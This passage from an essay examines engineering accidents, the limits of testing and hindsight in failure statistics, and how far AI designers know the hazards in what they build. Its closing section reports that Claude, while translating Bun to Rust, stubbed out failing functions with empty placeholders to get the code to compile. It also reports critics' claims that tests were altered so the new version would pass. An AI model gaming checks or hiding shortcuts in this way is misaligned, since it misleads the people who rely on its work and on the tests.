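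The false belief also weakened the inspections. A new inspection program for Boeing's older aircraft in the 1980s excluded the thin fuselage skin, because any serious damage there was expected to open a flap and be obvious. So Downer is right that a reasonable mistake about engineering contributed to the accident. But better maintenance would probably have prevented the accident even if no one had corrected that mistake, so Aloha 243 is a weak example of an unavoidable accident.

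### The de Havilland Comet

The Comet, the first jet airliner to enter service, fits Downer's definition better. Three Comets broke up in flight, one near Calcutta in May 1953 and two over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954. Investigators at first blamed the Calcutta crash on a storm. After the January crash, the airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets while engineers made dozens of modifications, none of which dealt with the real cause. Flights resumed on March 23, and the third aircraft broke up 16 days later.

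The cause was metal fatigue in the pressurized cabin. De Havilland, the manufacturer, had tested for this, and its test section had survived about 18,000 pressurizations. The figures that emerged from the official inquiry, which Lord Cohen led, show how misleading that result was:

| Fuselage | Had it already held twice the working pressure? | Pressurizations before it failed |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | Yes | About 18,000 |
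| Aircraft lost in January 1954 | No | 1,290 |
| Aircraft lost in April 1954 | No | About 900 |
| Aircraft tested in a water tank after the crashes | No | About 3,060, including earlier flights |

De Havilland's engineers had raised the pressure in a fuselage section to twice the working level to prove that the cabin was strong enough, and then used the same section for the fatigue test. The first test had made the metal more resistant to fatigue.

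Stress concentrates at the corners of openings such as windows. At double pressure, the metal at these corners stretched permanently, while the metal around it stretched only elastically, like a spring. When the engineers released the pressure, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the corners. This squeeze offset part of the tension from each later pressurization. If a pressurization would normally have put 40 units of tension on a corner and the squeeze was 15 units, the corner was under only 25 units of tension. Fatigue life rises steeply as tension falls, so the section lasted 14 times as long as the aircraft lost in January and 20 times as long as the one lost in April.

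De Havilland believed that a cabin that could hold twice its working pressure without damage would not fail from fatigue in service. The Cohen inquiry found that Britain's airworthiness authority and other experts had believed this too. Downer describes this situation, where a whole profession finds a false belief reasonable and the belief also shapes the test meant to check it.

Still, engineers of the time could have discovered the hazard. Gunmakers had been overpressurizing gun barrels since the early twentieth century to leave the same kind of squeeze in the metal. De Havilland could have run the fatigue test on a second, unused fuselage. On the six-step scale, the hazard was "unknown but findable".

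Even that second test could have misled the company. The fuselage in the water tank lasted more than three times as long as the aircraft lost in April. An engineer who had tested only that fuselage and trusted the result would have expected Comets to last about 3,000 flights.

### British Airways Flight 38

On January 17, 2008, a British Airways Boeing 777 from Beijing was approaching London Heathrow, about 720 feet above the ground, when its right engine lost power. The left engine lost power seven seconds later. The aircraft came down short of the runway, and all 152 people aboard survived.

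In its final report in 2010, the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch concluded that ice had probably restricted the fuel supply to both engines. Jet fuel always contains a little water. During the long, cold flight, ice had built up inside the pipes while the fuel flowed slowly. When the aircraft needed more thrust near the ground, faster-moving fuel carried the ice to a device in each engine that uses hot oil to warm the fuel. So much ice arrived at once that it blocked the device.

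The aircraft had met all the certification requirements. Investigators said the requirements did not cover this problem because nobody had recognized the risk when regulators wrote them.

Ice in fuel was an old problem, however. In the late 1950s the US Air Force attributed the loss of a B-52 bomber to it and began adding an anti-icing chemical to its fuel. Certification rules required an airliner's fuel system to keep working with water-saturated fuel, plus some extra water, at the worst temperature for icing. These rules covered ice that arrives steadily in the fuel, but not ice that collects in the pipes for hours and then comes loose all at once.

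Engineers therefore knew the ingredients of the hazard but apparently not the sequence. They could probably have found it with chilled fuel and a test rig, which investigators used after the accident. But the investigation took two years, even though investigators knew from the start that something had restricted the fuel to two engines within seconds of each other. Before 2008 no one had a comparable reason to look. Of the three cases, this is the best example of a hazard that nobody knew about.

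Flight 38 also shows why a second engine can give less protection than it seems to. If each engine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the two fail independently, the chance of losing both is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

or 1 in 100 million. But both engines on Flight 38 had been running on the same cold fuel, under the same conditions, for the same number of hours. If one hazard can stop both engines, the second adds little protection against it, and the calculation gives no hint that such a hazard exists.

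In November 2008, an engine of the same type lost power on another 777 over Montana for the same reason, and the crew restored power. Rolls-Royce, which made the engines, redesigned the part that had become blocked.

### Normal accidents, and whether Three Mile Island was one

The accidents Charles Perrow called "normal accidents" surprise everyone for a different reason. They result from combinations of small failures that are unremarkable on their own. Perrow thought such accidents were most likely in systems that are complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex in his sense if its parts can affect each other in unfamiliar or hidden ways. It is tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since trouble in the sociology department will not immediately stop work in physics. An assembly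 line is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow considered nuclear plants both complex and tightly coupled.

The number of possible combinations of faults makes such accidents hard to avoid. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts that can each develop a minor fault. Those parts form about 166 million sets of three. If each set had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of failing together and causing a disaster, the plant would have about a 15% chance of a disaster every year. Engineers could not study 166 million combinations, and almost every one they did study would be too unlikely to matter.

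Downer accepts this theory and compares normal accidents with his own category:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Why nobody foresees it | Too many possible combinations | A reasonable belief is false |
| Where it is more likely | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Is it likely to happen again in the same way? | No | Yes, until someone corrects the belief |
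| What engineers learn | Little, since they already knew that valves stick | Something new about how the system or its materials behave |

In Downer's summary of Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, moisture from a blocked filter interrupted the flow of cooling water. Someone had left the backup valves closed, and a tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve also failed, and its indicator gave a false reading. Downer writes that this exact combination might never recur even if the plant ran for ten thousand years.

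In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), Andrew Hopkins challenged the use of Three Mile Island as an example. He argued that the dangerous part of the sequence had already happened at Davis-Besse and that Babcock & Wilcox staff had described it in memos. He blamed the accident on ordinary management failures, such as not acting on a warning, and thought the plant's complexity did little to explain it.

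The facts support Hopkins. Downer writes that the relief valve failed to open, but it opened and then failed to close, as the one at Davis-Besse had. The main new factor at Three Mile Island was the closed backup valves. Operators opened them after eight minutes, and the President's Commission concluded that the delay had not significantly affected the outcome, though it may have added to the confusion.

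Hopkins's objection removes Perrow's best-known example, but the arithmetic about combinations still holds. Normal accidents may be real but rare. Perrow did not think most disasters were normal accidents, and he excluded Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl. Hopkins also complained that the theory does little to help prevent accidents. Downer considers this a strength because it makes people face the possibility that the only sure protection is not to build certain systems.

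Downer's claim about innovation is plausible, because engineers working with a new material or design have less experience to correct their beliefs. The Comet supports it, since no earlier airliner had repeatedly pressurized its cabin for flight at such heights. The other two cases fit less well, because their designs were established. The 737 had been in service for about 20 years when Flight 243's fuselage tore open, and the 777 for more than 12 when Flight 38 lost power. Both failed under conditions that their tests had not reproduced.

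Downer also cites Concorde, a supersonic airliner that departed radically from earlier designs. It crashed once in about 50,000 flights, near Paris in 2000, a rate he considers an order of magnitude worse than that of conventional airliners. But with only one crash, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million. The hazard was also known before the crash, in which a burst tire threw debris that led to a ruptured fuel tank. In 1979, debris from burst tires had punctured the fuel tanks of a Concorde leaving Washington.

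### How much a clean test record can prove

Even when a test reproduces real use perfectly, there is a limit to what it can establish. If a system fails in each trial with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

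After n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the refrigeration controller, 1,000 tests without a failure show only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 operating states are dangerous. The true figure was 1 in 100,000, 300 times smaller than that limit.

Regulators commonly require critical aircraft systems to have a failure rate of no more than one in a billion hours. Downer notes that a billion hours is more than 114,000 years. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this requirement takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years.

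Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered the usual workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program so that a disaster requires more than one version to fail. This multiplies the reliability only if the versions fail independently. They concluded that testing for independence to the necessary standard would be as impractical as testing the reliability directly.

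Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what testers should expect next. If they start with essentially no information about the failure rate and then observe t hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another s hours is

t / (t + s).

A program that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of getting through the next year. Testers would need to have seen it run for 99 years without failing to claim a 99% chance that it will get through the next one. They can claim a better chance from the same amount of testing if they have other good evidence, such as a long record with a very similar system.

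Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Boeing's 150,000 pressurizations were all on one fuselage, so for questions of wear they amount to a single trial. With n = 1, the exact formula gives p = 0.95, so one fuselage that survives 150,000 pressurizations shows, with 95% confidence, only that at most 95% of such fuselages would fail sooner. Because the test fuselage had sound glue, even this weak conclusion did not apply to an aircraft whose glue had failed.

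### What people can do about unknown hazards

Engineers can guard against some hazards they cannot name by making a structure stronger than they think it needs to be. The extra strength helps only if the unknown hazard tests that same kind of strength. The Comet's cabin could hold twice its working pressure, but this did not protect it from repeated pressurization at the normal level. Protections that limit harm regardless of its cause are more dependable. A gas alarm in the packing room would have warned the packer about escaping ammonia, whether the leak came from the restart routine or from a fault nobody had imagined.

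Gradual exposure means putting a few systems into use before many. It is especially useful against hazards that appear with age. If one aircraft has made many more flights than the rest, fatigue is likely to appear there first, while there is still time to protect the others. Gradual exposure helps less against hazards that strike at random. If the controller's maker had started with two cold stores instead of forty, the average wait for the first leak would have grown from 104 days to nearly six years. But the risk per hour of use would have been the same, and someone could still have died in the first leak. Starting small saves lives then if the first users have extra protection, or if the maker learns enough from the first leak to prevent others.

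Stable designs make past experience relevant. Downer argues that regulators can predict how reliable a new airliner will be because it closely resembles earlier ones, and that their tests and models would not be good enough alone. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and new composite materials for decades before adopting them. Waiting this long delays useful improvements. Stability can also give false reassurance, as the unchanged sensor on the 737 MAX did.

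Finally, people can learn from failures in service. After Aloha 243, the FAA required airlines to control corrosion and replace parts of the joints, and it required manufacturers to show through full-scale tests that widespread fatigue damage would not occur within an aircraft's design life. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the FAA later discussed about a dozen cases of such damage since the accident. In one of them, in 1998, maintenance staff found two cracks emerging from under a joint on a Boeing 727, took the joint apart and discovered a hidden crack 20 inches long. Downer argues that before Aloha, experts could look at such small cracks without understanding what they meant.

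This kind of learning depends on having many similar systems and finding out why one failed. Aloha's pilots landed their aircraft, so investigators could examine it. The first Comet lost in 1954 fell into the sea, and the next one crashed before investigators had found the cause. According to Downer, nuclear reactors are too few and their designs too varied for their service records to show whether the predictions about their safety are correct.

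## How often did the knowledge already exist?

The Comet and British Airways Flight 38 show that engineers sometimes build in a hazard that nobody has discovered, but a few cases cannot show how often this happens. That requires examining a large number of failures and checking whether the knowledge that could have prevented each one already existed. Investigators have done something close to this for construction and the chemical industry, and in both fields they concluded that the knowledge existed in about nine cases out of ten. But they did not all define knowledge the same way, and they looked for it when they already knew what had failed.

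### Construction

Sowers (1993), in *Human Factors in Civil and Geotechnical Engineering Failures*, evaluated about 500 failures, most of them from his own unpublished investigations. He traced 58% to design, 38% to construction work and 4% to operation. He also compared each failure with the technology of its time. The technology was absent in 12% of cases, the people responsible were ignorant of it in 33%, and they rejected it in 55%. By this count, the profession already knew how to prevent 88% of the failures.

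An engineer can reject current technology without knowing about the hazard it would have revealed. If he skips test borings to save money, for example, he may never learn about the soft clay under the site. On the six-step scale, that hazard is "unknown but findable". If he sees the clay in the borings and builds anyway, he has discounted the hazard. Both cases could count as rejection, so the share of failures in which someone knew about the hazard is probably well below 88%.

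A roof collapse in Jyväskylä, Finland, in 2003 shows the difference between knowing about a type of hazard and knowing that it is present in a particular building. *Design of Safe Timber Structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007) reports that four main trusses of an exhibition hall fell two weeks after it opened, under about a quarter of the snow that the building code required them to hold. The failure began in a joint that had only 7 of its 33 steel dowels. Every structural engineer knows that a joint needs its dowels, but a survey of the state of technology cannot show whether anyone knew that these were missing.

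Sowers's percentages also depend heavily on which failures he saw and how he sorted them. Most of the 500 were cases that had reached him as an investigator, and people are more likely to pay for an investigation when they suspect that somebody is to blame. The 12% is therefore less certain than it would be if the failures were a random sample, which would give a margin of error of about three percentage points. He also sorted the failures himself, and because most of the files were unpublished, other engineers could not easily check where he had drawn the line between ignorance and absence.

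A larger survey came from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, where Matousek and Schneider (1976), in *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, examined 800 cases of damage to structures. For 723 of them, they recorded how the people involved in the building had treated the influence that started the damage, such as a load the structure had to carry. Frühwald and colleagues give the results:

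| How people had treated the damaging influence | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| They did not consider it | 26% |
| They considered it incorrectly | 26% |
| They considered it insufficiently | 16% |
| They considered it and accepted the risk | 22% |
| Unclear | 10% |

In 64% of cases, someone had at least thought about the influence that did the damage. Unknown hazards could still account for more than the other 36%. De Havilland's engineers thought about metal fatigue in the Comet but misjudged it for a reason that no one in the industry had recognized, and in this table they would count as having considered it incorrectly. The 26% in the top row isn't a measure of unknown hazards either, because a designer can forget about a known hazard such as wind.

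Another breakdown from Zurich addresses the question more directly. According to a list on the OH CR4P! Blog, when engineers were at fault, the cause was insufficient knowledge in 36% of cases and an "objectively unknown situation" in 7%. The list is second-hand. The 7% may also be too low for failures in general, because it covers only cases where an engineer was at fault, and it is hard to fault an engineer for not knowing something that nobody knew.

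Frühwald and colleagues also reproduce a survey by Walker in which 7% of failures had unforeseeable prime causes. This matches the Zurich figure, but the match means less because Walker's category includes sabotage, misuse and natural catastrophes. Frühwald and colleagues write that failures occur "almost without exception" because of human error, and cite the engineer Kaminetzky, who divided all failures into ignorance, carelessness and greed. Kaminetzky's categories leave out failures that no one could have foreseen, so surveys that use them are not evidence that such failures are rare.

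### Chemical accidents

The other large count comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. For *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), the Board searched more than 40 sources and found 167 serious incidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. Over 90% of the incidents involved hazards documented in literature available to the industry.

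Many companies apparently did not look for information about these hazards. The companies the Board surveyed generally did not use the reference works and computer programs that identify them. Official lists did not help much either. The workplace safety regulator, OSHA, based its list of highly reactive chemicals on a table of 325 substances, whose ratings were originally meant for emergency crews. More than half of the 167 incidents involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor the Environmental Protection Agency's process safety rules covered.

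A list of dangerous chemicals also misses dangerous combinations. The Board attributed 36% of the incidents to incompatible substances, which may each be stable until they meet. A plant that uses 50 chemicals has

50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225

possible pairs, before anyone considers temperature, concentration or impurities. After an accident, investigators know which pair to look up. Beforehand, the plant's staff would have had to check all 1,225. That is a lot of reading, but a computer program can do much of it, so this search was far more practical than testing 100,000 operating states of a refrigeration controller.

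Before the accident at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, a customer had already noted the hazard on a safety data sheet. In April 1995 the plant was blending aluminum powder with sodium hydrosulfite for that customer. Both chemicals react with water, and water got into the blender, probably through a mechanical failure. The mixture ignited while workers were emptying the blender, and five of them died. The standard fire-safety ratings run from 0 to 4, and OSHA's list of reactive chemicals included only those rated 3 or 4. Napp's two ingredients were rated 1 and 2, and the mixture had no official rating, but the customer had rated it 3 on the data sheet.

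In other cases, no document about chemistry would have been enough to prevent the accident. In June 1999 a truck brought sodium hydrosulfide to the Whitehall Leather Company in Michigan during the night shift. The supervisor had only ever received one chemical on that shift, which the staff called "pickle acid", so he assumed that this was more of it and sent the driver to the pickle acid tank. The two chemicals produced hydrogen sulfide gas, which killed the driver. Knowing how they react would not have been enough because the supervisor did not know that they were about to be mixed.

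The Board could find causes and lessons for only 20% of the incidents, about 33. More than 60% of the incidents with some information about causes involved poor methods of identifying or evaluating hazards, so the evidence about why companies missed documented hazards comes from roughly 20 accidents. For most of the others, the literature shows that someone knew of the hazard, but not whether anyone at the plant did.

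Some of the documents could also have been written after the accidents. The Board wrote in 2002 that the hazards "are documented", including those behind accidents from 1980 onward. In February 1999, for example, Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania was making its first full-scale batch of hydroxylamine when the chemical exploded at a concentration of about 86%, killing five people. The Board cites a 2001 paper for the fact that hydroxylamine can explode at 85%. This case still belongs among the documented ones, because hydroxylamine was on OSHA's list of hazardous chemicals, but a reader who checked only the 2001 paper would wrongly conclude that the hazard was documented after the explosion.

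### Knowledge that exists and nobody uses

In *Learning About Ambiguity*, Robert Bea (2015), a civil engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, calls a hazard an "unknown knowable" if the knowledge exists but people have not properly found, analyzed or understood it. If the knowledge does not exist, he calls the hazard an "unknown unknowable", which people can learn about only during the life of the system. The first category is wide enough to include the undelivered warning before Three Mile Island, the unconnected facts at General Motors and the unread chemistry handbook.

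Bea has been a principal investigator of more than 30 major failures, including Piper Alpha, Columbia and the Macondo blowout, and has studied over 600. He does not say how many belong in each category, but he reports that risk analyses that omit human and organizational causes underestimate the likelihood of failure by a factor of ten or more. If such an analysis predicts one failure where ten occur, the omitted causes account for 90% of failures. But those causes include both knowable and unknowable hazards, as well as slips by people who knew what they were doing, so the 90% does not measure how often the knowledge existed.

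Bea also writes that he began his investigations wanting to learn why the large body of knowledge about preventing failures had gone unused or had not worked. An investigator who starts with that question is well placed to find neglected knowledge, but less likely to notice when the knowledge did not exist.

Other engineers and managers make the same claim without counting cases. Browning writes in *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects* that many surprises in projects, perhaps most, were knowable, and that inquiries commonly find someone on the project who knew. Aerospace America attributes aerospace failures more often to information that people had but misread or overlooked than to information they lacked. Engineering X, a program of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, argues from examples that the necessary knowledge often exists but goes unrecognized.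 They may all be right, but they rely on the same kind of evidence, inquiries into well-known disasters, so their agreement adds little support to the counts.

### What investigators see that others could not

Everyone who made these judgments already knew the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable once its outcome is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in experiments published in 1975. He gave people an account of a historical episode, told some of them the outcome, and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. People who had been told an outcome judged it more likely than people who had not, even though he had asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

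Engineers who investigate failures are aware of the problem of hindsight. Alvi warns in *Human Factors in Dam Failures* that it makes it hard to see why a decision made sense to the people who made it. One of his examples is the St. Francis Dam near Los Angeles, which collapsed in 1928 and killed at least 400 people. Leaking cracks had appeared in 1926 and kept getting worse. William Mulholland, the chief engineer, dismissed them as typical of such dams. He last inspected the dam 12 hours before it failed.

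To judge whether Mulholland's reasoning was sound, we would need to know how many dams leaked and stayed up. Alvi writes that hundreds of American dams have failed among tens of thousands, so suppose that 1% of dams fail. Suppose also that every dam that fails has leaking cracks first, and that half of the sound ones have them too. The chance that a dam with leaking cracks will fail is then

(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 2%.

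The cracks double the risk, but 98 out of 100 engineers who dismissed such cracks would never have had to explain themselves.

A few hours before the collapse, employees driving past the dam found a step a foot high across the road beside it. If half of failing dams and one in 10,000 sound dams produce such a step, the same calculation gives a 98% chance of failure. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the step is better evidence of negligence than the leaks. A warning is informative if it is rare at dams that survive, and investigators can't tell how rare it is by studying only the dam that fell.

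### One warning out of 500

Perrow objected that investigations examine only failures. His objection applies as much to the counts by Sowers, the Zurich researchers and the Chemical Safety Board as it does to Turner's 84 inquiry reports.

Suppose a firm's employees file 500 safety warnings a year, and one warning describes a fault that later kills someone. Investigators know which fault to search for, so they quickly find the warning and truthfully report that the firm had received it. Before the death, a manager picking one of that year's warnings at random would have had a 1 in 500 chance of choosing it.

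Investigators can even find a warning when the warnings were worthless. Suppose the firm's product has 1,000 parts, all equally likely to fail, and employees choose at random which part to complain about. When a part fails, the chance that at least one of the past year's 500 warnings was about that part is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^500 ≈ 39%.

If investigators search five years of files, with 2,500 warnings, the chance of finding a warning about the failed part rises to 92%. They could report that someone had raised concerns about the failed part in more than nine accidents out of ten, even though someone would also have raised concerns about 92% of the parts that never failed.

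Comparing the percentage of failed parts that employees had complained about with the percentage for other parts would show whether the complaints were useful warnings, just as including the undamaged flights changed the analysis of Challenger's O-rings. If employees had complained about 92% of the parts that failed and only 10% of the others, their warnings would have been valuable. Sowers, the Zurich researchers and the Board could not make this comparison because they counted only failures.

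In a study of Dutch building failures, the share of cases attributed mainly to design depended heavily on where the cases came from. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, by Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, compared newspaper reports, arbitration rulings and a confidential system in which people in the industry report mistakes. Design was the main source of the problem in 15% of the newspaper cases, 26% of the arbitration cases and 61% of the confidential reports. Most of the confidential reports came from building inspectors and structural engineers, and over 80% concerned mistakes caught before they did damage.

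Together, the three Dutch sources contained 741 cases from more than 20 years. Terwel and colleagues cite an estimate that the Dutch industry makes 20,000 building mistakes a year. Not all of these mistakes lead to failure, but the public record contains only a tiny, uneven selection of them. The share of design errors can vary fourfold depending on the source, so the share of hazards that someone knew about could vary as much.

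Frühwald and colleagues point out that the parties to a failure often have a strong interest in hiding facts, which makes failure statistics incomplete and biased. A builder who knew about a hazard has more to hide than one who didn't, so silence and missing records may lead investigators to understate what people knew. Hindsight may lead them to overstate it, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to calculate the net bias.

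The 500 warnings are also a weaker excuse than they seem. If an engineer needs two days to check each one, checking them all takes 1,000 working days a year, or the work of four or five people. A carmaker or an aircraft manufacturer could afford that, though a small firm could not. Ranking the warnings would reduce the work. If engineers can pick out the 20 most serious, with an 80% chance of including the fatal one, they need only 40 days to check the list. Each warning on it then has a 4% chance of being the fatal one, which is 20 times the chance for a warning picked at random from the 500.

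### How far "known somewhere" holds up

Hindsight makes a fact easier to find, but it doesn't change whether the fact was in a handbook before the accident. The claim that the general knowledge usually existed is therefore fairly robust. Sowers would have to be wrong about 190 of the 440 cases he attributed to ignorance or rejection (43%) for the knowledge to have existed in only half of all his cases. About 45% of the documents the Board relied on would have to be later than the accidents for its figure to fall to half. Errors that large are possible, but neither the selection of cases nor hindsight gives a strong reason to expect them.

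The claim that someone connected with the system knew about the specific hazard has much less support. The clearest evidence is the 22% of Zurich cases in which people had considered the damaging influence and accepted the risk. In another 42%, people had considered it, but incorrectly or not thoroughly enough. Some of them may have had all the facts, while others may have had no way of knowing better. The share of cases in which someone knew about the hazard could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly two thirds, and these counts cover only construction.

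Old industries also have an advantage over new ones, because every accident can turn an unknown hazard into a documented one. Suppose people in an industry never discover a hazard until it causes an accident, and each hazard then causes nine more accidents before everyone deals with it. Investigators would find that 90% of accidents involved documented hazards, even though no one had discovered any hazard in advance.

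Some accidents do repeat earlier ones. After a stadium roof in the Netherlands collapsed during construction in 2011, killing two people, the Dutch Safety Board doubted that the building industry was learning from its failures, since the causes repeated those of earlier cases. But builders have centuries of collapses to learn from, and the Comet's designers had no comparable record. A count made up mostly of repeated accidents is therefore of little use for estimating how often a new kind of system will fail for a reason nobody has yet seen.

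## Does an AI know about the hazards in what it designs?

AI designs things in two ways. One kind of program tries many designs, measures how well each performs and keeps the best. It can produce an excellent design with no record of why it works, because the program stores only designs and scores. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, works more like an engineer. It draws on what it learned from its training text, and it can give reasons for its choices and write down its doubts, so of the two, only a language model could have left a note like the one in the refrigeration programmer's notebook.

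### How much AI designs today

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work reached AL5, but more than 90% was at AL3 or above, a range that includes tasks where AI does large portions under close human direction.

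Mint puts the February figure below 1%, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March. The rise is steep either way, but Claude did part of the measuring. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, Anthropic sampled 20% of its activity each week in July, and an agent based on Claude cataloged 15,000 tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work and the lack of a standard method. The scale also doesn't show how closely the supervisors looked. A person who reads every line and a person who checks only the result both supervise, but only the first is likely to learn the design facts.

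METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In November it concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that METR thought AI's own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted parts of the report, so outsiders can't fully check it. Anthropic also builds AI with its own AI, so these figures probably overstate how much AI designs elsewhere.

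### One engineer and a million lines of code

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been crashing Bun. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there, so he has a reason to present Claude favorably.

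Translation is a limited form of design, because people had already chosen Bun's architecture. But it is useful as evidence because the old program shows what the new one should do, which makes it easy to tell the faults Claude introduced from those it inherited.

Sumner read much of the new code, but he could not have read all of it. The translation added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at one line a second without a break would take 280 hours, and 11 days contain only 264. He relied instead on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, and on other copies of Claude as reviewers. Each reviewer saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong.

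The reviewers found real faults. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library and then freed the block itself. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewer saw that the library would go on using the freed memory and then free it again. The reviewer was a fresh copy of the model that wrote the code, told to look for faults. The writer had the same general knowledge of how memory works but missed the fault while writing.

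Other faults got past the reviewers. By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version and broken in the new one, all of which his team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. He describes several:

| What went wrong | Why | Had anyone noted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Live updates broke in some web projects | A necessary step sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of release versions | Sumner mentions no note |
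| Some text with an odd number of bytes crashed Bun | Zig code ignored the leftover byte, and the Rust function stopped on it | Sumner mentions no note |
| A stray letter appeared after package names | Rust processed the color codes after inserting the names, not before | Sumner mentions no note |
| Large projects ran out of room for filenames | Claude had used a temporary number, and it stayed in the code | Yes, in a comment in the code |

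The filename fault is the closest real counterpart to the programmer's notebook. When Bun's main list of long filenames is full, Bun stores further names in blocks. Each block held 2,048 names in the Zig version, but Claude set the size to 64 and wrote in a comment that this was a "stand-in" until a later phase of the work supplied the real value. The change lowered the limit from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, and real projects reached the lower limit.

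So Claude had recorded a fact about the design, that the number was temporary. It did not write in the comment that large projects would fail, so there is no evidence that it had recognized the hazard. But a reviewer who asked what the number controlled could have worked out the hazard quickly. Nobody hid the comment, which was in the code among a million other lines.

The broken live updates had a different origin. Rust's documentation explains that the check in question is normally removed from release versions, and Claude writes Rust well enough that it almost certainly knew this. It could also see that a necessary step was inside the check, but it apparently never connected the two facts. At General Motors, different engineers knew two such facts, but here one model probably knew both, so a hazard can go unrecognized even when a single designer has all the relevant facts.

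Claude also took shortcuts that it could describe. When Sumner asked it to make the code compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders and began writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he reports that both habits stopped within hours. The rule is sensible for getting good code, but it could make hazards harder to find later, because a model can satisfy the reviewers by keeping the shortcut and leaving out the comment.

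### What the count of 19 leaves out

Sumner counted the 19 faults in July, before most users got the new version. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the new version's first stable release on August 20. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had been running on it since June, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the unreleased version's number in his own copy of Claude Code. By October, Bun had reached version 1.4.3, which fixed 166 issues (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*). That total can't be compared with the 19, since it may mix faults from the translation with older bugs and faults in new features.

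Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported in May that critics said someone had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass, and that users were finding errors the Zig version did not have. Sumner's list of 19 supports the second complaint. He says the team skipped or deleted no tests, which leaves open whether it changed any. The 3/n rule assumes that the tests don't change to suit the design, so if a designer can rewrite them, a clean result is weaker evidence than the rule suggests.

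Sumner also says the new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. His team added automatic tests that feed unusual input to the parts of Bun that read files. After 100 billion runs, the tests had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

The number of people who could notice a fault may be shrinking. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counts 15,800 changes in one month from Bun's automated account and 790 from Sumner. Piirainen is a disappointed user, but he quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes now come from "Claude prompting Claude". If no person takes part in a design decision, the knowledge behind it can exist only in the model or in what the model writes down.

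### A circuit that used physics its search had no concept of

The other kind of designer does not use comments. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a computer program to design a circuit by artificial evolution, and described the result in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000.

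Thompson used a chip whose internal connections a user can change, and gave the program a square of 100 cells on it. A string of 1,800 ones and zeros set what each cell did and which neighbors it listened to. The program began with 50 random strings and repeated the same steps:

1. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played both tones and measured the output.
2. It gave a higher score to a circuit whose output differed more between the tones.
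3. It made 50 new strings by combining the better ones and flipping a few digits at random.

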